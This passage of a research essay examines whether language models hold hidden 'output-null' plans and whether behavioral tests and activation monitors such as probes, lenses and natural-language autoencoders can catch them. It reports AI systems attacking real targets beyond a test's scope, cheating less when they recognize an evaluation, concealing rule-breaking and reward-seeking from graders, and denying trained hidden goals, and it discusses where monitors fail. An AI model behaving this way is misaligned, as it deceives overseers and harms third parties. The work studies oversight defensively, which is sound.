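### A definition that excludes silent plans

The best-documented plans affect the output before the planned word appears, partly because of how researchers define planning. Under Hanna and Ameisen's definition, the "accountant" features count as a plan only because they also shape the word before the noun, which makes them output-potent at that position.

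*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives a newer example. Gurnee and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 complete a couplet that began "The soldier marched into the night," and it wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight." Their Jacobian lens already showed "fight" at the start of the second line. When they swapped the lens's direction for "fight" with its direction for "light", the model wrote "morning light" instead of "coming fight". The plan had influenced the word before the rhyme. But they made the swap at every position, including the one where the model chose "coming", so the result doesn't isolate the effect of "fight" at the start of the line.

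A plan with no effect on the output would not meet Hanna and Ameisen's definition until it acted. If "output-null" describes a plan at one position rather than at every position, though, a plan could be output-null at first and meet the definition later. Like preparatory activity in motor cortex, Haiku's "rabbit" features could leave the choice of "His" unchanged at the newline and then help produce "like" three words later.

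Gurnee and colleagues came closest to a strict test in an experiment on introspection. They told a model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations, and started its answer with a claim to have detected one. They added the direction for a word such as "lightning" throughout the user's message. In most trials the model named the added word when the answer called for it, and the direction did not make it write the word earlier in its response. A representation of a word can therefore affect a later output without making the model write that word sooner. However, the researchers added the representation themselves, and they tracked only that word's ranking, not the whole distribution.

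| Representation | Does changing it change a later output? | Effect on the current distribution |
|---|---|---|
| "Accountant" features, Qwen-3 14B | Removal not tested on the noun | Raises "an"; barely affects "a" |
| "Rabbit" features at the newline, Claude 3.5 Haiku | Yes | Not reported |
| Newline activations, Gemma-3 27B | Yes | Not reported |
| "Fight" direction, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Yes | Changes an earlier word, but the swap covered every position |
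| Added "lightning" direction | Yes | Tracked for one word only |

### A result the model computes but does not say

A model can also compute an intermediate result that it never writes. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", and it correctly answered 27. In their attribution graph, the features for 4 + 5 push the model to say "9" by default, but when the context shows that there is more to calculate, they also activate circuits that use 9 as a step toward the answer. Separate features for the type of expression help determine which circuits the model uses.

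This suggests one way a model could hold back content that would otherwise reach the output, and it could hold back a plan in a similar way. But the 9 isn't a plan, because the model doesn't go on to write it. It also isn't output-null, since the model uses it to choose the next token, so removing it should change the 27.

Gurnee and colleagues found the same kind of sequence in a longer arithmetic problem. Claude Opus 4.5 answered "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7" with 49. At the last token of the prompt, their lens showed 21, then 42 about 8% of the model's depth later, and finally 49. Activation patching confirmed that these values mattered at the depths where the lens showed them. The model had finished using both intermediate results before it wrote anything.

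If a prompt asked for the answer first and the working afterward, the model would need the 9 immediately and again when it wrote the working. It still might not carry the 9 forward, because it could recalculate 4 + 5 from the prompt.

*Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) describes a model that does seem to recalculate. The model solved small systems of equations by writing out its reasoning, including an intermediate value, b. Before the reasoning began, probes could partly read b from the activations. The researchers then replaced the model's whole state from layer 12 onward with the state from a different problem, either at the end of b's equation or at the last token of the prompt. In a check on 40 pairs of problems, this never changed the b that the model wrote. The model restated the equation and worked from that text.

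### Thinking of one thing while writing another

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), which Anthropic first published in 2025, Jack Lindsey asked Claude models to write a given sentence while thinking about an unrelated concept, such as aquariums, and to write nothing else. Lindsey made a vector for each concept from the activations that concept normally produces, then measured how closely the model's activations aligned with that vector as it wrote the sentence.

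Every model represented the concept more strongly than a set of unrelated words, and more strongly when told to think about it than when told not to. In Opus 4.1, about two thirds of the way through the layers, the signal was strong but uneven, spiking on particular tokens with no obvious pattern. The difference in strength between the two instructions usually emerged in the second half of the model and shrank toward the final layers.

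The models differed most in the last layer. In Claude 3 models, the concept's representation was still above the baseline there, which Lindsey compares to a "motor impulse" to say the word. In Opus 4 and 4.1, it had fallen back to the baseline. Lindsey calls this representation "silent" and concludes that it had effectively no effect on the output.

Other researchers have since found the basic effect in many more models. Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models*, tested 25 open models with 4 to 744 billion parameters on 50 sentences. They divided the increase in a concept's strength by its normal variation between sentences. At the layer where it was highest, this ratio was 16 in GLM 4.6V but less than 1 in GPT-OSS 20B. In Gemma 3 27B, it peaked at 6 about 90% of the way through the layers, so the concept was still strong close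 to the output.

Kowalski and colleagues found the strongest signals on punctuation and on words such as "the". They suggest that the model has more spare capacity at these tokens because it has less to represent about them. Models could also control, to some extent, when they represented the concept. When told to think about it only at the end of the sentence, Gemma 3 27B represented it much more strongly in the last third. No model could confine the concept to a particular layer on request.

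Gurnee and colleagues showed that models can do calculations, in addition to holding a concept, while copying text. They told Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 while copying "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". Partway through "crookedly", their lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven". In the last few layers it showed only the rest of "crookedly". They describe this kind of processing as invisible in the output distribution.

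In *The Elephant in the Question*, Braun, Rohrbach and Cavallaro (2026) used a different method to find held concepts. They took models that can both write text and draw pictures, and used each model's own image generator to draw what an activation contained. When they told one model, Show-o2, to think about a bicycle while copying a sentence, the activations on the word "the" produced a bicycle in all three attempts. The activations produced no bicycle when the model was told to think about a rose or wasn't told to think about anything.

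### Why a silent concept is not yet an output-null plan

None of these experiments tested whether the held concept caused a later output. The model had instructions not to write about the concept, and each trial ended when the sentence did. The concept also came from the prompt rather than from the model. Lindsey acknowledges that the activity could be a by-product of an intention to write related words, despite the instruction not to.

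The experiments also didn't show that the concept left the output distribution unchanged. Lindsey measured how much of the concept vector remained in the last layer, but didn't remove the concept earlier and compare the probabilities. A concept can disappear before the last layer and still determine the output. Gurnee and colleagues asked a model how many legs the animal that spins webs has. Their lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, and replacing it with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 questions of this kind, such swaps redirected Sonnet 4.5's answer 70% of the time.

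Braun and colleagues saw a concept disappear in this way. They asked Show-o2 questions such as which continent the biggest land animal lives on, which requires identifying the elephant without naming it. Just before the model answered, they could draw the unnamed object from layer 24 on 11 of 15 questions, but they couldn't draw it from layer 27 on any of them. The method still worked at layer 27, since activations from sentences that named the object produced it every time. So the model had probably converted "elephant" into "Africa" by that layer.

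A signal that fades before the output in one context may reach it in another. *Latent Introspection* reports that a model's responses denied that anyone had added a concept to its activations, even though the logit lens showed clear signs of detection that weakened in the final layers. When the prompt included accurate information about how AI introspection works, the model's sensitivity to added concepts rose from 0.3% to 39.9%.

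Copying is also a poor task for finding output-null directions, because the next token is almost certain. Suppose the correct token has a probability of 99.9% and "aquarium" has a probability of one in a million. A direction that raises the logit of "aquarium" by 3 makes it about 20 times as likely, but 20 in a million is still so small that the distribution hardly changes, even though the direction promotes the word. In an open-ended sentence where "aquarium" started at 5%, the same change would raise it to about 51%.

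The selection of trials adds to this problem, because Kowalski et al. and Braun et al. kept only trials in which the model copied the sentence nearly word for word. This excluded cases where the concept had seriously disrupted the text. Kowalski et al. also tried a harder task and found that Gemma 3 27B factored polynomials just as accurately while thinking about an unrelated concept. But many of the model's output probabilities could change without affecting its accuracy.

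### The missing experiment

Nobody appears to have applied the motor cortex method to a language model. *Decoding Neural Population Dynamics through Robotic Analog* shows what this could involve. In its robotic system, more than half of the variance in activity during movement lay in the null space of preparatory activity, and vice versa. This measurement can't show that a particular preparatory signal causes a later action, but researchers could test that directly in a language model by removing the signal.

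Rhyming couplets are a good place to start, because the planned word and the position that seems to hold it are already known in some models. The experiment would have five steps:

1. **Find a planning direction.** Compare activations at the newline for first lines that lead to different rhyming words with the same sound, such as "rabbit" and "habit". The first lines have to differ, because the same prompt always gives the same activations at the newline, whichever ending the model later samples. Check on new couplets that changing this direction changes the last word.
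2. **Remove it at the newline only.** Replace the activation's component along this direction with its average over other couplets, and check that later layers don't restore it.
3. **Measure the present effect.** Compare the probabilities for the first word of the second line with and without the direction.
4. **Measure the later effects.** Keep the original words of the line fixed and compare the probabilities at every later position, including the last word.
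5. **Repeat with other directions.** Use random directions with changes of the same size as a baseline, and directions matched for their effect on the last word.

The matched directions could represent something else that influences the rhyme, such as the poem's topic. They would be scaled so that removing them lowers the probability of the planned word as much as removing the plan does. Comparing the two shows whether a change that affects later output usually also affects the current output.

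Suppose, using invented numbers, that "rabbit" normally has a probability of 60% at the end of the line. Removing the planning direction cuts this to 20% but shifts only 0.2% of the first word's probability between tokens. Removing random directions shifts 0.3% on average and lowers "rabbit" by half a percentage point. Removing matched directions shifts 9%, so changes to the first word's probabilities are easy to detect at this position. This would be strong evidence for an output-null plan, because removing the planning direction has a large effect on "rabbit" but affects the first word no more than removing a random direction does.

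Other invented results would point to different conclusions:

| Shift in the first word | Fall in "rabbit" | Shift from matched directions | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 40 points | 9% | An output-null plan at the newline |
| 9% | 40 points | 9% | A plan that already affects the output |
| 0.2% | 40 points | 0.2% | The first word resists change, so the direction may not be special |
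| 0.2% | 0.5 points | Not applicable | No sign that the model relies on this direction here |
| 9% | 0.5 points | Not applicable | Information for the current word, not a plan |

If they got the third result, researchers would need another test at a position where the next word is less certain. The fourth result wouldn't rule out a plan stored in more than one place. Gemma3 27B can get the rhyme sound from either the newline or the last word of the first line, so researchers would also have to test removing the information from both.

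A plan's effect on the current output will probably never be exactly zero, so researchers should decide in advance how small an effect counts as no change, for example a shift of less than half a percent of the probability. They should also confirm that their measurement can detect a plan that does affect the current output, such as the "accountant" features that are active before the model writes "an".

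Measuring every position would also show when a plan starts to affect the output. With invented numbers again, removing "rabbit" at the newline might shift 0.2% of the probability at "His", 0.3% at "hunger", 1% at "was" and 12% at "like". The plan would be output-null for the first two words or so and output-potent by the fourth. If the shift stayed near zero until "rabbit" was due, the model would be planning the rhyme in advance without using it to choose the words before it.

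A second version of the experiment could use a choice the model makes silently. Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, their lens showed "soccer", and swapping it for "rugby" changed the answer. Researchers could have the model write a few sentences on another subject between choosing and answering, and remove "soccer" at the positions before the answer. If the model had already chosen, its answer should change while the probabilities for the unrelated sentences stay nearly the same. If the answer stayed the same, the model might have stored its choice elsewhere, or might not have chosen until someone asked.

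## Can behavioral tests miss a plan that has not yet shown?

Most safety tests are behavioral, meaning testers give a model a task and judge what it writes or does. They can't detect a plan this way until it affects the output. Ma and Rui warn that if models plan in ways outside observers can't see, standard tests may systematically underestimate how much the models plan.

Suppose a model writing ten files of code holds a plan, from the first file on, to leave a security flaw in the tenth. If that plan were output-null, a tester who stopped after nine files would see nothing unusual, though checking the tenth could reveal the flaw. No experiment has yet shown an output-null plan of any kind.

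### The same text recreates the same plan

In a standard transformer, the activations at each position depend only on the weights and the tokens up to that position:

state after token t = F(weights, token 1, token 2, ..., token t)

Software usually saves the keys and values from earlier positions, but only to save time. If it deleted them and gave the model the same tokens, the model would compute the same keys and values again. The only random step is sampling the next token, which then becomes part of the text. Any plan the model holds is therefore a function of the text so far.

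A model can't carry a plan from one conversation to the next in its activations, because each conversation starts from the weights and a new text. It would have to form the plan again from something in the new text, or write a note to a file, which a tester could also read.

Someone reading the text usually can't work out the plan, because the computation that produces the plan involves billions of weights. But anyone with both the model and the text can recreate the plan without knowing what it is.

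Recreating the model's state requires the complete text, including the developer's instructions, the results of any tools and any reasoning the model wrote before its answer. Outsiders can't recreate the state if the company shows them only a summary of that reasoning. Rerunning a model on different hardware can also very slightly change the numbers it computes, which matters mainly when two tokens are almost equally likely.

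### Continuing many times from one point

A tester can save the text at any point and let the model continue from there as often as needed. If each continuation has a probability r of showing the planned behavior, then for n continuations:

chance of seeing it at least once = 1 − (1 − r)^n

If a plan shows in 60% of the continuations sampled from the same point, five continuations give a 99% chance of seeing it at least once. If it shows in only 1%, it takes about 300 to reach a 95% chance. Neuroscientists can't resample this way, because they can't return a monkey's brain to exactly the state it was in before a reach.

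Sampling many continuations can show what a plan leads to without examining the model's internals, but it doesn't prove that there was a plan. If 60 of 100 continuations of the couplet about the carrot end in "rabbit", the model may have chosen the word at the newline or only when it reached the end of the line. The difference may not matter for a safety test, since a security flaw does the same damage whether or not the model planned it.

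A behavioral test can reveal a plan only if the continuation reaches the point where the plan affects the model's behavior. That point could come hours into a task, or it could depend on an event, such as the model finding a password. In that second case, testers have to supply the event, usually in a simulation, and the simulated event becomes part of the text the model uses to compute its next step.

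A recent incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before their release, shows how much repeating a test can matter. AISI asked Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and left internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions outside the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, and these actions affected real people and organizations. At that rate, a single run would have had a 79% chance of showing no such actions, and ten independent runs would have had about a 10% chance.

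In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then rebuilt the situation as a simulation and ran it again. Mythos 5 again attacked frequently, even in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The same method would work for studying a hidden plan, though this incident isn't evidence of one.

### How many tests are enough?

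Repeating a test covers only one starting text, and there are too many possible texts to try them all. Qwen3-32B's vocabulary allows about 23 billion texts of just two tokens. Testers can try only a sample, which can easily miss a rare behavior.

Suppose a behavior appears once in every 100,000 tasks, and that the tests are independent and resemble real use:

| Number of tasks | Expected appearances | Chance of at least one |
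|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 300,000 | 3 | 95% |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | More than 99.99% |

If a behavior appears about once in 100,000 uses, a developer that ran 10,000 tests would probably not see it, but it would appear about ten times in a million uses. Ten thousand tests without the behavior rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 1 in 3,300, which still allows up to about 300 appearances in a million uses.

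Testers can improve their odds of seeing a rare behavior by choosing tasks that are likely to provoke it. If the right kind of task raises the behavior's rate from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, then 10,000 such tests will almost certainly show it. But the testers have to guess what kind of task that is.

A larger sample doesn't help much if it lacks the right conditions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts for cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems. The search found four serious incidents, all in tests built by the same outside partner. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Without that mistake, the same tests couldn't have led to a break-in at a real company.

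Someone also has to notice the behavior. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts found only three of the four incidents because it missed a set of transcripts in which the model had internet access.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) calls severe misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer didn't intend) that is pervasive and still unknown "very unlikely". For severe misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, it makes the weaker claim that the expected harm is low, and it lists as a limitation that some forms may be harder to find and more harmful than the company expects. This fits the arithmetic above, since ordinary tests are much better at finding common behavior than rare behavior.

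An output-null plan wouldn't change the figures in the table, which count completed tasks, but testers would lose any early sign of it. A tester might find a plan for the tenth file in a run that never reached that file if the plan slightly changed the first nine. If the plan were output-null until the tenth file, the tester could find it only in runs that got that far.

### When the model recognizes a test

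The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) defines evaluation awareness as a system's ability to recognize when someone is testing it. The model may write that it is being tested or only represent this internally.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warned that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. The accompanying technical report, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had anticipated. A Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives examples. In 96% of episodes in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in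 its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

Anthropic's figure for Mythos 5.2 is lower but measures something more specific. As cheema explains, an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviewed each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant the model's awareness of the test was connected to a concrete choice it made. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

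These percentages don't measure how much the behavior changed, or in which direction. cheema criticizes Anthropic for giving almost no estimate of either, although the company acknowledges that evaluation awareness affects its confidence in the model's safety.

A small experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can greatly change its behavior. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task designed to tempt them into cheating. Adding one line that identified the task as part of a benchmark of agent behavior lowered Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the result very tentative, and chose a line that had seemed especially telling in earlier work. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2 is the same underlying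 model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards.

If recognizing a test reduced the behavior in the table by the same proportion, 10,000 tests would have about a 2% chance of showing it instead of 10%. If the behavior disappeared whenever the model recognized a test, and the model recognized 96% of them, only 400 tests could show it, and the chance would be 0.4%. This second case is deliberately pessimistic, because a model that considers whether something is a test may not conclude that it is, or may not act differently if it does.

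Models can also behave worse when they think they are being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the real people it was attacking were part of a simulation. They recommend that evaluators count bad behavior as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they noticed the evaluation, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

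Awareness of a test is information about the present situation, not a plan, and it can change the very next token. A model also doesn't need a lasting plan to behave well in tests and badly elsewhere, since its weights could produce one behavior when the text looks like a test and another when it doesn't. Awareness would become part of a plan if, for example, recognizing a test led the model to hold back an action until later in the same task.

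Because a model's internal state is a function of the text, testers can make a test harder to detect by starting from transcripts of real use, with the users' permission. If every token is the same as in the original conversation, so are the activations, and the model cannot distinguish the copy from the original. This advantage shrinks as the conversation continues, because simulated users and tools may reveal that it is a test. Old transcripts also can't cover situations that haven't come up yet.

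### Reasoning in vectors instead of text

All of this depends on the text being a complete record of what the model has received. It wouldn't be complete for a model that reasons in continuous vectors. At each reasoning step, the model would feed a vector, such as its final residual vector, back in as the next input instead of choosing a token. It would return to ordinary tokens only for its answer.

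A vector can hold much more than the 17 bits or so that a token can carry. For example, a vector of 5,120 16-bit numbers takes up 81,920 bits. The model probably couldn't use all of that capacity, but it wouldn't need much of it to store a plan.

Feeding back the final vector would also let it carry an output-null plan from step to step, which it can't do in a standard transformer. The next step would receive the whole vector, including the directions that the unembedding barely reads, where such a plan could be held.

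This would weaken the argument from recomputation but not always defeat it. If the vector steps involve no randomness, a tester who repeats every step from the original prompt will get the same vectors and so the same plan. The Feedback Transformer and LIFT also feed back more than a token, but they compute all of it from the text, so the same text recreates the same state.

The argument fails in two cases. If the vector steps include random noise, starting again from the prompt may produce a different plan, and the transcript doesn't show which one the model had. If the system saves vectors after a conversation and loads them into the next one, a plan could pass between conversations without appearing in any text. In both cases, testers could not repeat the continuation from the transcript alone, but they could if the developer saved the vectors and let them restart from those.

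It isn't clear how far developers have adopted such designs. The leading models that AISI tested in 2026 still write out reasoning that people can read, as Gemini 4 Argon's comment about its evaluators illustrates. They might also use vector steps between the words, and companies rarely publish the full architecture of their strongest models. A tester who wants to rely on recomputation therefore has to ask the developer whether anything other than the text carries over from one step or conversation to the next.

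## Can a monitor read plans from activations?

Behavioral tests have to wait until a plan affects the output, but a monitor that reads activations might detect it earlier. Several tools could serve as such a monitor. They differ in which directions of the residual stream they can see and in what they need beforehand:

| Tool | What it reads | Can it see output-null directions? | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
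| Written reasoning | Text | No | A model that writes out its reasoning |
| Logit lens | Activations, through the unembedding | Barely | Only the model |
| Linear probe | Activations, in any direction | Yes | Labeled examples |
| Sparse features | Activations, as far as the features cover them | Sometimes | A trained transcoder or autoencoder |
| Verbal description | Activations, through another language model | In principle | One or two more trained models |

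### Plans the model never writes down

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which helps a monitor only if the writing reflects what the model is doing. Lindsey and colleagues traced a case in which it did not. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a problem that required multiplying cos(23423) by 5, and told it that the user had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. Haiku can't directly calculate that cosine, and it gave a value of about 0.8, which leads to 4.

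The attribution graph showed that the model had worked backward. Features for the suggested 4 combined with features for the upcoming multiplication by 5 to produce 0.8. Suppressing these features moved the response away from 0.8, and when the researchers suggested a different final answer, the written steps led to that answer instead. Haiku could solve the square root of 0.64, and on that problem it reached the correct answer whatever the user suggested.

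This resembles backward planning in Hanna and Ameisen's sense because the final number determined an earlier one. But the user supplied the target, and the researchers already suspected what they would find. A monitor would have to detect such a case without prior guidance on where to look.

Newer models also leave relevant information out of what they write. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a training task in which Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros. It used one anyway and included the line "No_macro_used=True" in its script. A tool that puts activations into words produced descriptions of misleading a grader, but the model wrote nothing about this. In another test, Claude Opus 4.6 almost always answered a request for an odd number with an even one if its instructions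 showed that even numbers earned a reward. It never mentioned the reward. This behavior was sensitive to small changes in the prompt.

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) calls reliance on written reasoning fragile. It cites incidents in which developers accidentally put training pressure on that reasoning, and evidence that models can do more and more without it.

### Looking through the unembedding

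The logit lens applies the unembedding, so it detects almost nothing in the effective null space. In the three-coordinate model described earlier, its result is the same for any value of b, the output-null coordinate. Kuleshova and colleagues' DarkLens measures the directions that the logit lens misses, but only as a single number. Xu found that the weakest directions in real models still affect the choice between likely words, so the logit lens is only partly insensitive to them.

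The lens also shows only single tokens. It might reveal "rabbit", but no token stands for a plan to put a security flaw in the tenth file. The Jacobian lens has the same limitation, though it could reveal a planned word that the unembedding would miss.

### Probes for deception

A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation:

score = w · h + constant

The weights w can point in any direction, so in the three-coordinate model, a probe with weights (0, 1, 0) reads b exactly. But finding the right weights requires labeled examples, and there is no obvious source of activations labeled "hidden plan". Researchers have mostly trained probes to detect lies instead.

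Papers on lie-detecting probes usually report AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen lie above a randomly chosen honest response. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gets 1. According to *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), linear probes from 2025 reached 0.96 to 0.999 on kinds of strategic deception that were not in their training data.

Hollinsworth and colleagues extended this to AI agents that carry out long tasks. They collected 163,016 transcripts, half of which contain a statement that the model had clear reason to believe was false. They trained several kinds of probe on them. The most flexible is a small transformer that reads six layers at every token of the latest exchange.

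To test the probes, the researchers gave agents an ordinary task and, in some runs, secret instructions to do another as well. After each step they added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers "No" and "Yes". The probes' best AUROCs on two sets of tasks were 0.987 and 0.980, slightly above the 0.977 and 0.976 of the best monitors that read the agents' actions as text. The gap was wider when false alarms were limited to 1%, where the best probe on Qwen3.5-397B caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the relevant steps than a text monitor. The researchers set the alarm thresholds on the test data, so real error rates could be higher.

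This experiment didn't test whether a probe can detect a plan before an agent acts on it. The agents had their secret instructions from the start, but the researchers labeled every step before the hidden task began as honest, so a probe that detected the plan during those steps would have scored worse. Relabeling the same recordings could show whether early steps differ between agents with and without a hidden task, although the instructions supplied that task, not the model.

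Hollinsworth and colleagues' tests on hidden goals are closer to the problem of plans. The tests used eight versions of a Qwen model, each trained to pursue a different hidden goal and deny having it. The same denial could be a lie from one version and true from another, so nobody could tell from the text alone whether it was a lie. The probes' AUROCs were between 0.904 and 0.997 for five versions, and 0.83, 0.81 and 0.63 for the other three.

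These goals were not necessarily output-null, because much of the information about them was available in the next-token distribution after a suitable follow-up question. Comparing the probabilities that the models gave to "Yes" and "No" after that question worked about as well as the probe, with a median AUROC of 0.913 against the probe's 0.908.

A probe also can't find a goal that isn't active. One version of the model promoted a fictional cloud company, but only to users whom its instructions identified as business customers. The probe caught 94% of the false denials with those users, at a false-alarm rate of 2%, but only 2% with free-tier users, which is no better than chance. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal with free-tier users.

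A probe can also learn the wrong signal from its training examples. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, probes trained only on honest contexts scored near zero on lying models at the final layer, meaning they got nearly every comparison backward. Probes trained on both honest and deceptive contexts scored 1.000. In honest examples, the truth always matches the answer the model is about to give, so a probe trained only on them can't learn to tell the two apart.

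A plan detector could fail in the same way. If the plans in its training examples all affect the current output, it may learn to detect that effect and miss an output-null plan. The examples should include pairs with similar next-token distributions but different later behavior. Researchers could create these pairs by sampling many continuations of each text and labeling the text by how the model behaves in them, provided the behavior is common enough to appear.

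A single probe may not be enough even for detecting lies. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) improved AUROC by 0.032 with a single general probe. Choosing the best probe for each type of deception after the fact would have improved it by 0.108.

### Features that need no labels

Researchers can use sparse features to look for plans without knowing in advance what a plan looks like. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that had learned to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's responses during training, and to keep quiet about it. One feature that represented these flaws was active in all 100 short conversations, whatever the subject, but in only one of the 100 without the conversation format. One of the model's habits was to add a verse about the poem it had just written. Suppressing the feature and related ones cut the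 probability that it did so from about 48% to 12%.

The tool's training data affects what it can find. Lindsey and colleagues trained their transcoder on data that included the invented documents describing the flaws. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder for a similar model but left those documents out of the autoencoder's training data. The autoencoder revealed individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the idea that connected them. A monitor built from a sparse autoencoder's features could miss a plan that rarely or never appeared in the autoencoder's training data.

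### Descriptions in plain English

The newest tools describe activations in words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' natural language autoencoder consists of two networks that start as copies of the model being studied. One writes a short description of an activation, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training minimizes the average squared distance between the original and the reconstruction, so it doesn't need labeled plans. The autoencoders for three Claude models captured 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

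Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on Claude Opus 4.6 with the couplet about the carrot. At the newline, before the model wrote the second line, the description mentioned a rabbit as the likely ending. They then changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description, turned the original and edited descriptions back into activations, and added the difference between them at the newline. With strong enough steering, the model stopped writing "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But the steering succeeded only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd. Replacing the whole activation with the edited version had no effect in Opus 4.6, but it worked in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

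The timing of a description can also be evidence against a plan. Opus 4.6 used a calculation tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492, but reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. Descriptions mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive.

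When researchers made prompts more realistic, signs of evaluation awareness generally became less common in the descriptions, as expected. Automated investigators with access to the descriptions could also discover why the model that exploited reward models behaved as it did, without seeing its training data. But the descriptions often made false claims about the text. Broad themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred across several tokens were more likely to be true.

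*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested whether the descriptions help a monitor tell true accounts of a conversation from false ones. For each of about 95 conversations, a language model wrote short true accounts and made false versions by changing one or two details. Another model had to identify the true account using the description of a single activation near the end of the conversation. On a scale where 0% is no better than using a description from a different conversation and 100% is perfect, it scored 12% for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% for Gemma-3-12B. When given the conversation itself, it scored 92% to 100%.

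Denamganaï also added hints to multiple-choice questions and ran the models without the hints to see whether the hints had changed the answers. A linear probe on the activations could detect when a hint had caused an answer. The tool's descriptions never mentioned the hints, so they left out information that the activations contained.

Accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee that a description means what it seems to. If one network always wrote "mouse" for a rabbit and the other always read "mouse" as a rabbit, the reconstruction would be just as good, but a person would read the wrong plan. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little evidence of such codes when they paraphrased or translated the descriptions. Denamganaï found signs of private conventions in only one of two autoencoders.

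A monitor could ask about a plan directly using an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. However, *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that oracles often answer even when their confidence is low. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that further training on activations related to a concept can leave an oracle unable to detect that concept.

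### Most alarms would be false

Even an accurate monitor raises mostly false alarms when plans are rare. If r is the share of responses with a plan, c the share of those that the monitor catches, and f its false-alarm rate on the rest, then:

share of alarms that are correct = rc / (rc + (1 − r)f)

Suppose one response in 10,000 carries a plan, and a monitor catches 99% of plans but also flags 1% of harmless responses. In a million responses, it catches 99 of the 100 plans and flags 9,999 harmless responses, so only about 1% of its alarms are correct.

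Published probes can do worse than this at similar false-alarm rates. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe for falsification on transcripts from Gemini agents. The probe had an AUROC of 0.979, but it caught only 56.8% of the positive transcripts at a false-alarm rate of 2%, and 18.9% at 1%. The activations came from a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it read the transcripts, so the probe could not detect a plan in Gemini's own activations unless the text revealed it.

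The table applies these rates, and the rates for the denials to business customers, to a million responses containing 100 plans in total. It is only an illustration, because the original tests were about deception rather than plans.

| Rates | Plans caught | False alarms | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical monitor (99%, 1%) | 99 | 9,999 | 1.0% |
| Hollinsworth and colleagues, business customers (94%, 2%) | 94 | 19,998 | 0.5% |
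| *AgentDecept*, looser threshold (56.8%, 2%) | 57 | 19,998 | 0.3% |
| *AgentDecept*, stricter threshold (18.9%, 1%) | 19 | 9,999 | 0.2% |

Checking every step of a task makes false alarms more likely. If a harmless task has 100 steps, each with an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, it has a 63% chance of triggering at least one.

A monitor like the hypothetical one is still useful because it narrows a million responses to about 10,000 for closer examination. If a second monitor with the same accuracy but independent errors checked those, about 98 plans and 100 false alarms would remain, so about half the alarms would be correct. Two probes that read the same activations would probably make some of the same mistakes. It might help more to combine a probe with a different kind of check, such as continuing the text many times to see what the model does.

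Verbal descriptions suit this later stage because they take too much compute to use everywhere. Each takes about 500 tokens to write, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

### What developers do

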